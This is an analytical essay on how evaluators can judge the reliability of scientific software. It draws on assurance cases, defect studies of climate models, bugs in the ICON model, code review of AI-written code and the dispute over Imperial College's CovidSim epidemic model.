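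An evaluator could define a fault broadly enough to include wrong theories, and Bertolino and Strigini say that "perfection" should mean meeting the real requirements, not just a written specification. But code reviews and unit tests provide little evidence about the theory. The evaluator would need other process evidence, such as a panel of hydrologists having examined the assumptions one by one. The argument would also need a second premise, that theories which pass such panels usually turn out to be adequate. Oreskes and colleagues cited a small review of old groundwater forecasts in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately, which casts some doubt on that premise.

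### Should evaluators look at the process or the product?

People who certify safety-critical software have argued about this for decades. Traditional standards prescribe methods, and a developer who follows them can claim the corresponding level of safety. The National Research Council thought this was a mistake. A good process is strong evidence in a factory because the factory makes thousands of identical items and you can judge the rest by inspecting a sample, but software developers rarely make the same thing twice. The Council accepted that better processes can lead to better software, but it judged the correlation too weak to serve as evidence of dependability, and noted that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. It also worried that developers would follow the standard and then claim success without any direct evidence about the program.

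Jackson's article builds on the Council's report, so the two are not independent sources. He argues that developers should produce direct evidence that their particular system has the properties that matter. Their claim about the system then doesn't depend on whether their methods work in general, and they can focus their effort where it helps most. He gives the example of the avionics standard, which requires an expensive form of test coverage for critical code, although studies had not yet substantiated the benefits of that coverage.

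Neither the Council nor Jackson thinks evaluators can ignore the process. The Council says that a case for a system "will inevitably involve appeals to the process by which the software was developed". One reason is that the evidence has to be about the program actually in use. In 2003, officials certified one version of an electronic voting system, but the voting booths used a different one. Testing the certified version could not have revealed the mismatch, but a reliable record of what was installed would have. Jackson concludes that certification based entirely on the product makes no more sense than certification based entirely on the process.

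He also suggests why burdensome processes seem to go with dependable software even where there is little evidence that the processes work as intended. Companies with strict rules may attract and reward people who are meticulous and dislike risk. If so, those people are partly responsible for the track record. A university group that copies an aerospace company's checklist may not get the same results, and an evaluator who sees only the completed checklist could be badly misled. The next section examines the evidence on whether particular practices predict fewer errors.

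The case for direct evidence is strongest where such evidence is available. Testers can measure a radiotherapy machine's dose with a dosimeter. The developers of the waste-site model can test their code directly, for example by comparing its results with exact solutions, but they cannot directly test its prediction for the year 3000. Accepting only direct evidence for that prediction would mean rejecting every model.

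### Assurance cases

The Council and Jackson both recommend presenting the evidence in an assurance case, which they call a dependability case. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. The developers first state the exact claim and how confident they want to be in it. They then break the claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence or an explicit assumption.

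For a radiotherapy machine, the top claim might be that no patient receives an overdose. That claim depends on others: that the software sends the right signals, that the beam hardware responds correctly to them, that the patient keeps still, and that staff put the right patient on the bed. Tests and proofs can support the claim about the software. The claim about staff is about how the hospital works, and Jackson stresses that a case has to include operators when safety depends on what they do.

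The same method would work for the storm surge model from the first section, whose purpose is to tell forecasters whether the water will pass a danger mark within 48 hours. The developers might support it like this:

- The program solves its equations correctly. The evidence is a set of comparisons with exact solutions, and a code review.
- The equations describe real surges well enough. The evidence is the model's results for past hurricanes.
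- The wind forecasts and maps of the sea bed that go into the model are accurate enough. The developers assume this, and name the agencies responsible.
- The forecasters are running the version that the developers tested. The evidence is the release log.

The first and last items rest partly on process. If somebody wants to use the model to set the height of a sea wall for the next century, those two items carry over almost unchanged, but the second needs evidence about storms in a warmer climate, and the third needs a forecast of winds and coastlines that no agency can vouch for. Writing out the case keeps the good evidence for the code from hiding the lack of evidence for everything else, though it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

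Jackson asks that a case be auditable, complete and sound. An auditable case takes an independent reviewer much less effort to check than it took to write, and the Council suggests a tenth of the cost or less. A complete case leaves no gaps in the argument for the reviewer to fill. A sound case does not, for example, assume without good reason that two components fail independently. Both sources also want developers to build the case alongside the software, while they remember why they made each decision and can still choose a design that is easier to argue for. Many scientific programs are decades old, and nobody wrote such a case at the start.

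An assurance case can still be wrong. Jackson gives the example of binary search, a standard method of searching a sorted list. Computer scientists had proved it correct, and programmers relied on it for a generation before somebody found a flaw in a widely used version. The proof assumed that the sum of two numbers would never exceed the largest integer the machine could hold, which was reasonable when memories were small. If a hidden assumption can go unnoticed in a proof about a few lines of code, it can easily go unnoticed in an informal argument about an aquifer. The Council adds that a modified system is a new system, so developers have to review the case whenever they change the program.

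### Can anyone understand a large simulation?

Some philosophers doubt the assumption made so far, that examining a program's parts tells an evaluator something about the whole. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, start from the number of possible paths through a program, which doubles with each "if this, do that" instruction. With one such instruction every ten lines, a 1,000-line program has 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. Testing them all at one per second would take trillions of times the age of the universe. Symons and Horner put the practical limit for exhaustive testing at around 300 lines, while most scientific programs have more than 50,000. They conclude that scientists cannot know how errors are distributed in such software. They grant some truth to the reply that a rigorous development method would reduce the errors, but say that no known or generally accepted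 method reliably produces correct software.

3,000 runs without a failure, chosen to match actual use, support a failure rate below one in a thousand whether the program has a thousand paths or 10^30, because paths that users almost never take contribute almost nothing to the failure rate. Pollsters likewise don't need a larger sample for a larger country. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, object that running a program for a long time still covers only a tiny fraction of its paths. This is true, and it matters when the use changes. A climate model run with very high emissions might enter code for an ice-free Arctic that no run under present conditions has touched. The objection is therefore strongest for outputs that nobody can check.

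Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, claim that when a complex climate model fails, it is extremely difficult or even impossible to tell which part caused the failure. If so, the model can only be judged as a whole, a position they call confirmation holism. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their three reasons. The modules interact continually during a run, so the output is not a sum of separate results ("fuzzy modularity"). Programmers add inelegant fixes that make the current version work and that nobody fully understands ("kludging"). Later parts of the model come to depend on those earlier choices, which makes them hard to remove ("generative entrenchment"). This would undermine much process evidence, because a careful review of each module would reveal little about how the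 modules behave together.

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, replies that these are symptoms of poor engineering. Programmers who divide a system into components with clean interfaces don't need to follow every path from beginning to end. Suppose the 1,000-line program consists of ten modules of 100 lines that affect each other only through a few well-defined values. Each module has 2^10 paths, so there are about 10,000 to test instead of 10^30 (plus whatever it takes to check the connections). In a study Newman cites of a large, long-lived software system, defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as defects in one component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release. Early shortcuts create what programmers call technical debt, which leads to errors and extra maintenance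 later.

Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, argues that good engineering cannot solve the problem, because modellers have methodological reasons for breaking modularity. One reason is tuning. For example, climate modellers set the number for how readily air takes up moisture by looking at cloud cover in the whole model, so the value partly compensates for errors elsewhere. Correcting one of those errors may therefore make the overall results worse. Two modules can have a clean interface in the code even though the numbers in one depend on mistakes in the other.

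Newman seems to be right about finding coding mistakes, and Lenhard about judging the science. Newman's evidence is about software defects, and there is no obvious reason it wouldn't apply to climate models. But no programming standard can separate clouds from aerosols if they affect each other in the atmosphere.

Lenhard and Winsberg's stronger claim, that diagnosis may be impossible, doesn't fit well with what climate scientists do. O'Loughlin describes how scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research found that their model ran too hot when they gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the main cause to the way it produced clouds in the presence of aerosols. A holist could answer that the clouds were to blame only in combination with the rest of the model. O'Loughlin responds that a holist could say this whatever the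 scientists found, which would make the evidence irrelevant, and that Lenhard and Winsberg themselves appeal to evidence from climate modelling. Diagnosis therefore seems possible but laborious. It also depends on noticing that something is wrong. The scientists could see that the temperatures were too high, but a fault that affects only the simulated climate of 2100 might go unnoticed.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that people can be justified in trusting a large simulation even though nobody can follow every step of it. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with a reliable espresso machine. If it makes a good cup today, it will probably make a good one tomorrow, and the drinker needn't know how it works. Durán and Formanek list four sources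 of reliability for simulations: verification and validation, agreement between models with different structures, a history of successes and failures with the techniques, and expert knowledge. They don't think that Newman's good engineering removes this opacity, because engineers deliberately hide the details of one layer of a program from people working on another.

This is a more careful version of the three-step argument at the start of this section, and it has the same weak point. People know that an espresso machine is reliable because they have drunk the coffee. Durán and Formanek do require researchers to give reasons for thinking that each source is reliable, which Goldman did not, but they say they cannot answer where this chain of reasons ends. For a model with checkable outputs, it can end in successful predictions. For models whose outputs cannot be checked, validation against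 data is mostly missing, and models may agree because they share a mistake. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that trust in climate simulations therefore depends largely on experts, although they rate expert knowledge as a rather weak source in general. Strigini and Povyakalo explain one reason for caution, which is that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn whether each was right. Weather forecasters and bookmakers get that kind of practice, but nobody has had it with hundred-year projections.

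## Do code review and development practice predict correct results?

An ideal study of whether careful development leads to correct results would record how the developers of many programs worked and compare each program's output with the right answers. For scientific software, the right answers are often unknown, so researchers have mostly counted faults in the code or fixes by the developers instead. Both counts depend partly on how thoroughly people looked for faults.

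### Hatton's two experiments

In *The T-Experiments*, Hatton (1997) described two studies of commercial and scientific software, conducted from 1990 to 1994. In the first, he used automatic tools to check 3.3 million lines of Fortran and 1.9 million lines of C without running the code. The code came from 123 packages in about 40 fields, including nuclear engineering, aerospace and medical systems. The tools looked for misuses of the programming language that are likely to cause a failure at some point, such as using a variable before giving it a value. All the packages were in regular use, and their developers believed they had fully tested them.

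Hatton found about 12 serious faults per thousand executable lines of Fortran, and between 5 and 8 in C (his figures for C disagree). The rate varied enormously between packages, but he saw no relation to the field or to how safety-critical the software was. The worst package, which Hatton called a very expensive random number generator, was for nuclear engineering and had 140 faults per thousand lines, after weighting each fault by how likely it was to cause a failure.

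He also concluded that serious faults were common whether or not the developers had a quality system, meaning formal company rules for developing and checking software. But he did not give separate fault rates for the two groups, so quality systems may still have reduced the number of faults.

The first study could not show whether these faults spoiled any results, so the second compared outputs. Oil companies use seismic data, the echoes of sound waves from layers of rock, to decide where to drill. Competing firms had each written their own software to process these data in secret, often from the same published mathematics. Hatton tested nine of these packages on the same data from a survey at sea. A 46-page document specified the order of the calculations and the value of every adjustable setting, and he compared the results at a series of points in the processing.

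After the first step, which only read the data from tape, the packages agreed to about six significant figures. The typical difference grew to about 8% by the fourth point and around 100% by the last, where a geologist would start interpreting the data. By then the packages agreed to only about one significant figure, and geologists relied on two or three. Experienced geoscientists who saw the nine versions confirmed that the differences could change their conclusions about where the oil and gas lay. Hatton noted that a company could drill a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place.

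Differences between computers explain little of this, since a single package run on different machines gave answers that agreed to four figures. When Hatton reported discrepancies to the developers of several packages, they found a fault every time, and fixing it removed the discrepancy. Hatton later added in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that some of these faults had stayed hidden for many years of running time.

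Every company in the second experiment had a quality system and a written testing policy, some of them exceptionally thorough. These clearly did not guarantee accurate results, though they may have helped, since the experiment included no company without them for comparison. Seismic software also had a lower rate of detectable faults than average in the first experiment, yet the outputs still disagreed. An evaluator who visited any one of these companies and read its procedures would probably have been reassured.

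### Counting defects in climate models

Pipitone and Easterbrook compared two full climate models and one ocean model, from modelling centres they did not name, with well-known open-source projects, including Apache, which runs websites, and VTK, which draws scientific images. They counted as a defect any problem that somebody had thought worth fixing. In each project's bug tracker, they counted the reports that developers had labelled as defects and marked as fixed. They also searched for words such as "bug", "fix" and "correction" in the notes that programmers write when they change the code. They used each count to calculate defect density, the number of defects per line of code, excluding blank lines and comments.

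They also had to decide which release each defect belonged to. One of their rules assigned a defect to a release if it came up within six months of the release date. Another assigned it to a release if it came up between that release and the next. The median defect densities under these two rules were:

| Project | Fixes, six-month rule | Reports, six-month rule | Fixes, next-release rule | Reports, next-release rule |
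|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean model | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| First climate model | 1.17 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Second climate model | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Apache | 3.59 | 0.76 | 12.50 | 3.44 |
| VTK | 1.22 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.01 |

Pipitone and Easterbrook concluded that the climate software was at least as good as the other projects. They also cite Hatton's rule of thumb that three to six defects per thousand lines indicate high quality. The climate models look much better than Apache but no better than VTK, which has about as many fixes per thousand lines and fewer defect reports than any of the climate models. The figures also depend heavily on the method. Changing the rule for assigning defects to releases more than triples Apache's density of fixes.

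Pipitone and Easterbrook offered six possible explanations for the low counts, three of which would be good news. Climate modellers are experts on the subject and use the models themselves, so they may make fewer mistakes about what the program should do. They may also have a rigorous process. An earlier study by Easterbrook and Johns at the Met Office found that every change went through code review, with a small number of "code owners" controlling changes to their parts of the model. Or modellers may be so afraid of introducing errors that they work slowly and think longer about each change, which reduces their scientific output.

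The other three explanations would produce low counts even if the code had many faults. Modellers regularly run only a few of the possible configurations, so faults in the rest of the code may go unnoticed. Climate models may also be unusual in how they respond to bugs. Some bugs make the model crash or produce an absurd climate, and modellers fix them before anyone counts them. Others make little difference because the simulated climate has many ways of moving energy around. Finally, modellers may put up with defects that don't seem to affect the science, or work around them instead of fixing them. About a decade later, Easterbrook's *Models, Data, and Wisdom* still listed all six as hypotheses.

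Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering data, drew the opposite conclusion in *Low defect density implies climate code less, not more, reliable* (Shape of Code). He accepted the numbers, but pointed out that an easy way to get a low defect density is not to look very hard for defects. Apache has millions of users who in effect test it, while a climate model tends to have users at only one site. People can also tell when a web browser or word processor does the wrong thing, but this is hard to tell with a climate model because of the oracle problem.

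Suppose one program has 10 faults per thousand lines and its many users find 30% of them. Another has 20 faults per thousand lines, and its few users find 3%. Their measured defect densities are 3 and 0.6 per thousand lines, so the second program looks five times better even though it has twice as many faults.

Jones went further and inferred that the climate models were unreliable. This doesn't follow from the numbers, because a low defect count could result from either good code or a lack of searching for defects. VTK is also a problem for his argument, since it has thousands of users and hardly any reported defects (although its developers may just not have recorded them in the tracker). He said he would want to know how much of the code the test suites covered and how the developers had worked out the expected results. The second question is at least as important, because a test can run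 every line of a program and still compare its output with a wrong expected result.

Pipitone and Easterbrook had anticipated much of this. They noted that the count depends on how much testing the developers do, how many users there are, and whether people report problems. They consider defect density "effectively meaningless" for comparing quality if these factors differ between projects, or if nobody knows whether they do. The number of users certainly differs between Apache and a climate model. The centres that agreed to take part may also have cared more about quality than others. The study is therefore better evidence of how many bugs modellers notice and fix than of how many exist.

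### Which bugs do climate modellers fix?

In 2025, Proske and Melsen published interviews with 11 scientists and programmers who work on the ICON climate model at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. According to a summary in the science magazine Eos, the interviewees said they check new code before adding it to the model but usually don't test it afterwards. They then assume the code is correct until the model behaves strangely or somebody happens to spot a mistake while reading the code for another reason. Even a crash doesn't always make them look for a bug, since they trade stability for speed and sometimes push the model beyond what it can handle. If they suspect a bug but expect its effect to be small, they may decide that fixing it isn't worth the time, in which case it would not appear in a count of fixes.

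Proske (2025), in *Dealing with bugs is part of climate modeling*, reports that technical testing of new ICON code is highly standardised, while scientific testing is not. An evaluator who asks for records will therefore probably find the most complete ones for technical questions, such as whether the program runs properly. Assessing whether it simulates the climate properly depends more on the judgement of individual scientists.

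The interviewees thought ICON was imperfect but "good enough" to forecast the weather or to study how extra carbon dioxide affects global temperature. This is close to the idea of fitness for purpose, and it seems reasonable for programs that often have more than a million lines. But a developer who calls a bug minor has some use of the model in mind. Someone who uses the model differently may never hear about that decision, and Proske and Melsen warn that users could misunderstand the model's limits.

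One ICON bug went unnoticed for almost ten years. *A case for open communication of bugs in climate models* (Proske, Brüggemann and colleagues, 2024) traces it through the history of the code. In March 2015, a programmer added an option to switch off the drag of sea ice on the ocean, presumably for testing. A later change was meant to keep the drag on whenever the model simulated moving ice, but the programmer seems to have copied an earlier check without fully adapting it. The code printed the correct warning but then did the opposite, so the drag was always off.

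The bug had little visible effect when the model divided the ocean into cells 40 km wide. With 5 km cells, the model could represent small ocean eddies. Without friction from the ice, these became much too strong and tore the ice apart, and in one run a hole spread over half of the Arctic basin. The modellers first tried to remove such holes by adjusting the model's settings. They found the cause at a week-long workshop in March 2024, after noticing in their plots that the ice was drifting along with the eddies when it should have been slowing them down. After they fixed the bug, the Antarctic sea ice became too thin, because they had tuned the model with the bug in it.

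Proske and colleagues think careful code review could have caught the mistake, and they doubt any test would have, apart from scientists examining the results. This is some evidence for review, but it comes from one case judged in hindsight. They also think the case supports Pipitone and Easterbrook's idea that bugs in climate models are either obvious or irrelevant, since this one was obvious at high resolution and arguably irrelevant at low resolution. But the modellers could not have known which it was until they tried the higher resolution.

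*Physical understanding of bugs to improve the representation of the climate system* (Segura, Hohenegger and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in the ICON climate model. Over dry land, the atmosphere received only 70% of the heat that the model had calculated the ground should give off directly to the air. Fixing this increased rainfall over tropical land and brought the ratio of land to ocean rainfall close to observations. A model can run for years with an error like this, but the error matters a great deal to anyone using the output to plan for droughts. The European Geosciences Union's *human errors in snow models* (2023) reports that Ménard and her co-authors found human error to be widespread in snow models and thought it was slowing scientific progress.

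### Comparing development practices

Comparing developers who work in different ways would be more informative. Pipitone and Easterbrook reprint a list of failure rates after delivery, in which IBM's normally developed software had 30 failures per thousand lines and its Cleanroom software had 3.4. In Cleanroom development, programmers try to prevent faults by specifying the program precisely and checking the code against the specification before anyone runs it. An air traffic control system whose developers used formal mathematical methods had 0.8 failures per thousand lines.

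These differences are large, about ninefold for the two IBM figures, and they favour the more careful methods. But nobody assigned projects to methods at random. A company might well choose Cleanroom for a project with clear requirements and give it to its best programmers, and clear requirements or better programmers would reduce failures under any method. The number of users and the way people counted failures may also have differed. The figures are consistent with either a large or a small effect of the method.

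Evaluators sometimes judge code by how tangled it looks. Hatton compared about 20 years of defect records for the NAG library, a collection of numerical routines in Fortran, with two measures of this. One was cyclomatic complexity, which is how much the code branches. The other was the number of "goto" statements, which make a program jump to another place and which style guides discourage. Neither correlated significantly with the number of defects. The developers may have tested the complicated routines more thoroughly, but an evaluator who relied on either measure to find the faulty routines would have done badly.

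Bioinformatics researchers can often test tools on data with known answers, so they can check which features of a project go with accurate results. Gardner, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice*, found that tools tended to be more accurate if their developers kept working on them. Citation counts and choice of journal did not predict accuracy. A follow-up, *A bioinformatician, computer scientist, and geneticist lead bioinformatic tool development*, found no significant relation between accuracy and the developers' academic field. An evaluator should therefore probably give more weight to a long record of maintenance than to signs of prestige.

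Tools may be maintained partly because they are accurate, though. People adopt the tools that work, report problems with them, and give the developers a reason to continue. These developers also find out when their tools are wrong, because somebody regularly tests them against known answers. A group that maintains a model of the climate in 2100 can't test its main output this way, so years of maintenance may improve the model's accuracy less.

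### Code written by AI

AI now writes much of the new code at many companies, which has changed what code review involves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and by then the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

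The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If human review had been preventing many serious faults, and AI review was a poor substitute, one might expect developers to have undone more changes afterwards.

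The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the codebase than a new feature. The researchers took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They did not rule out slower damage, since these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. Less reassuringly, they estimated that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

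The revert rate may have stayed flat because human reviewers had never caught many serious faults, because AI reviewers caught the same ones, or because the AI wrote code with fewer faults. The shift to automated review reached all the developers at about the same time, so there was no comparison group to separate these explanations.

Reviewers are commenting less elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. For changes with no trace of AI use, the share that another person had formally reviewed stayed at about 80% throughout. For changes with traces of AI, it was typically about eight percentage points lower. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 level for changes without traces of AI, and to 36% for changes with them. An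 evaluator who checked only whether a second person had reviewed the human-written code would have missed this decline. Fewer comments don't necessarily mean worse review, because automated reviewers may have dealt with the simple problems first. Still, a record that every change was reviewed is probably weaker evidence than it was in 2024.

In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI-assisted coding gave them more and larger changes to review, which can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help review code did not report less difficulty keeping up. Some companies have stopped human review entirely. The software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

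Whether this matters depends partly on whether AI and human reviewers notice the same things. *PROBE* (2026) found that leading coding agents detect different bugs from the ones a project's maintainers fix. A group that replaces its human reviewers with AI may therefore catch some faults they missed but miss others they would have caught. Using both could catch more than either would alone.

### What a revert rate can reveal

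Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change. The company that He and colleagues studied sells software to other businesses, and its customers are likely to complain when a feature stops working. A climate model that leaves out the drag of sea ice produces a slightly different ocean, which no customer will complain about. The ICON mistake stayed in the code for almost ten years, during which it added nothing to any count of reverts or fixes. Under Pipitone and Easterbrook's six-month rule, it would count against a release from around 2024, and the earlier releases that contained it would appear to have fewer defects than they did.

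A change in quality is also harder to detect when users notice few of the errors. Suppose 2% of changes to a program make its results wrong while people review the code carefully, and 3% do after review becomes superficial. If users notice 80% of these errors and the developers revert them, the revert rate rises from 1.6% to 2.4%. Researchers would need about 4,800 changes from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. If users notice only 5% of the errors, the revert rate rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, and researchers would need nearly 80,000 changes from each period. A large company can produce that many, but few scientific groups can.

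Researchers could test code review more directly by planting known faults in a scientific program and counting the faults that reviewers find, much as Hook did to measure how well tests detect faults. They could choose faults that change the results without causing a crash, and compare human and AI reviewers on the same code. They would not need to know the model's correct output, because they would already know where the faults were. The experiment would not show how many natural faults there are, or whether those are harder to spot than the planted ones.

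## What did reviewing the code settle about the Imperial College epidemic model?

Report 9 (Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team, 2020), dated 16 March, projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody tried to control COVID-19. The figures came from a program, now known as CovidSim, that Neil Ferguson's group had adapted from its earlier influenza model. CovidSim simulates every person in the country, assigns them to households, schools and workplaces, and uses random numbers to determine who infects whom. The British government had shown no sign of planning a lockdown, but it imposed one within ten days of the report. In *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge called the model one of the key drivers of that decision.

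Ferguson's group did not publish the code with the report. According to The Spectator Australia, Ferguson said it was largely undocumented and would make little sense to outsiders. In late April the group released a version that programmers from Microsoft and elsewhere had cleaned up, so critics never saw the original. John Carmack, a video game programmer who helped with the clean-up, described the original as a single 15,000-line file, in tweets quoted in boomzilla's forum thread *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*. A pseudonymous review on Lockdown Sceptics, a website that opposed the lockdown, attacked the released code, and the MP David Davis questioned what he called "secret and potentially flawed calculations".

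### Runs that did not match

A computer's random numbers usually come from a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a fixed sequence. Two runs with the same seed and the same inputs should therefore match exactly, even though the model uses random numbers. The Lockdown Sceptics review said CovidSim's runs did not match. This was the most serious complaint because it suggested that nobody could reproduce the results.

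The main example came from researchers at the University of Edinburgh. CovidSim takes a long time to build its simulated population, so it can save the population to a file for later use. Medical Brief reported that the Edinburgh team got quite different results from two runs that were identical except that one created this file and the other loaded it. A commenter on *Quiz* (2020), a blog post about the dispute, explained that saving and reloading made the program seed its random numbers twice, which changed the sequence. The developers fixed the bug two days after the report. Holsti (2020) pointed out that this was a programming error but not non-determinism, because the different sequence came from a different choice of options.

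The bug probably did not affect Report 9. The commenter thought the programmers had introduced it during the clean-up. Even if the original code had contained it, the effect would have been much like choosing a different seed. The gap between runs could still look alarming, and one participant in boomzilla's thread put it at 80,000 deaths. *Quiz* suggests that much of the gap came from differences in when the simulated epidemic took off. Suppose deaths double every five days, and chance delays one of two otherwise similar epidemics by five days. On any day in the growth phase, the delayed run will show half as many deaths, but both may end with nearly the same total.

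Runs also differed because of multi-threading, which splits the work among several processor cores. The cores don't always finish in the same order, so when CovidSim set up its population, it could put a person in a different household or school from one run to the next. A developer quoted in boomzilla's thread said that the resulting populations were statistically equivalent, that disabling one line of code would make them identical, and that single-threaded runs were already repeatable. The developers had accepted the variation in exchange for speed. The variation makes debugging harder, because a programmer may be unable to reproduce a strange result, but it should have little effect on an average over many runs.

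Critics objected that averaging runs cannot correct a fault in the program, which is true if the fault pushes every run in the same direction. If a mistake made everyone 10% too infectious, averaging a million runs would give a precise but wrong answer. Nobody showed that either kind of mismatch had this effect, but it was fair to ask what else the developers had missed.

### Missing tests and unexplained numbers

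The critics also found no automated tests in the code. A simple test comparing a saved-and-reloaded run with an ordinary one would have caught the seeding bug before outsiders did. The project's public page, *CovidSim* (MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis), now describes test scripts that use artificial data and states that the documentation is sparse. The lack of tests removes one reason to think Report 9 was free of errors, though it doesn't show that the report contained any.

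The longest list of complaints came from SciTools, a company that sells tools for checking code. In *Analyzing the Imperial College COVID simulation model source code* (2021), an engineer examined the program without running it and counted 1,287 issues. Of these, 724 were unexplained constants, most of them harmless values such as 0 and 1. The function that reads the model's parameters was so tangled that the company's software could not draw a diagram of it. In nine places, the core code tested whether two calculated decimals were exactly equal. Rounding can make such a test fail, so the program might, for instance, miss the day a policy should change.

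The engineer concluded that there had to be bugs, but did not identify one that had changed a result. Tangled code is also a weak guide to where the faults are, as Hatton found with the NAG library. The reviewed code had 47 files, while the original was a single file, though the engineer believed this was the March 2020 code. Rob (2020), in *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*, dated the earliest public version to 22 April. Carmack, who had worked on the code before its release, said it did better under analysis tools than a lot of more modern code, and that the bugs he knew of were mostly in parts the program wasn't using.

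Defenders replied that most research software looks like this. Thimbleby (2023), in *Improving Science That Uses Code*, found evidence that they were right, though that doesn't make the Imperial code more reliable. He sampled 32 papers that relied on code, from three journals in July 2020, and none gave evidence of proper testing. Eight promised code on request, but none had supplied it almost three years later. Ferguson argued that careful engineering would have delayed the report, and he later estimated that locking down a week earlier might have saved 20,000 lives. The urgency was a good reason not to tidy the code in March 2020, but the group had been using versions of it since about 2005 and could have tidied it earlier.

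### What the rerun showed

In May 2020, Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the simulations for CODECHECK, a project he had co-founded to test whether other people can repeat published computations. His output files were identical to those Ferguson had generated with the same cleaned-up code. They differed from the numbers printed in Report 9, mostly by less than 5%. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* attributes the differences to the new code being deterministic, slightly different population data, and Eglen's use of an average of ten runs where Report 9 had used one. The small differences also suggest that relying on a single run had little effect on the report's results.

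Eglen's rerun did not show whether the original program would have given the same numbers. A team of computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań later obtained the original and reproduced Report 9 exactly, but only on Microsoft's cloud computing service. They failed to reproduce it on a Linux machine and did not investigate why.

University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researcher confirms reproducibility of high-profile Imperial College coronavirus computational model* notes that Eglen did not review the epidemiology, which people on both sides of the public argument tended to overlook. Even the code's defenders mostly accepted that it was untidy, and Eglen's certificate confirmed that the results were reproducible, but neither fact shows whether the model's projections were right. A program that mistakenly halved every death count would pass Eglen's check as long as it did so every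 time, and a well-written program would still be wrong if it used the wrong fatality rate.

Writing a new program from the published description would be a stronger check, because the new programmers would be less likely to repeat the original coding mistakes. In *The Challenges of Replicating the Ferguson Model*, Saunders describes an attempt to do this at the University of Manchester. The difficulties included the computation needed to simulate about 67 million people, and Saunders also mentions "thousands of lines of undocumented C". Untidy code can matter even when it contains no errors, because it makes this kind of check harder.

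For the headline figure, though, a rough check needs no code at all. In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, the fraction z of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

1 − z = e^(−Rz),

where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. Report 9's main value for R was 2.4, which gives a z of about 0.88. Great Britain had about 65 million people, and the report assumed that about 0.9% of those infected would die. Multiplying these together gives roughly 510,000 deaths. The match is closer than such a crude calculation deserves, but it makes it very unlikely that a bug had inflated the headline several times over. It also shows that the figure depends mainly on R, the fatality rate and the assumption that nobody changes their behaviour, none of which a code review would test. The report's projections for different policies had no such simple check, since they depended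 on when each measure started and stopped.

### Which inputs mattered?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output, and it doesn't require knowing the correct output. The analyst gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, runs the model many times with different combinations, and measures how much the output varies. The analyst can then calculate the share of the variance (a standard measure of spread) that each input causes by itself, called its first-order Sobol index. For example, if a model's output is 3a + b, and a and b are independent and equally uncertain, then a causes 90% of the variance and b causes 10%, because variance grows with the square of the multiplier.

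The same team from Amsterdam, London and Poznań published such an analysis of CovidSim in 2021. Many of the model's 940 input parameters had no role in simulating COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial group, the team varied 60 of them in exploratory runs and kept the 19 that had the most effect. It then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In both, the government closed schools and universities, isolated cases, quarantined their households and told everyone to keep their distance. The government switched the closures and distancing on and off according to the number of new intensive care patients.

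Three parameters accounted for about half the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before cases isolated. Cleaner code would not have made the values of these parameters any more certain.

In the stricter scenario, Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths. The average across the team's runs was almost twice that, and a few outcomes were five or six times as high. The report's figure was near the bottom of the range containing the middle 68% of outcomes, so about five in six outcomes had more deaths. The single published number was therefore on the optimistic side in this scenario, although many critics had accused the model of exaggerating.

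The team also found that CovidSim amplified uncertainty. The inputs had an average standard deviation of about 20% of their mean. For deaths, the figure was about three times as large in the stricter scenario (61%) and twice as large in the other (39%). A correct model has to amplify small differences in growth rate, because growing epidemics do. If cases double every five days, they grow about 1,000-fold in 50 days. If they grow 10% faster, they grow about 2,000-fold in the same time.

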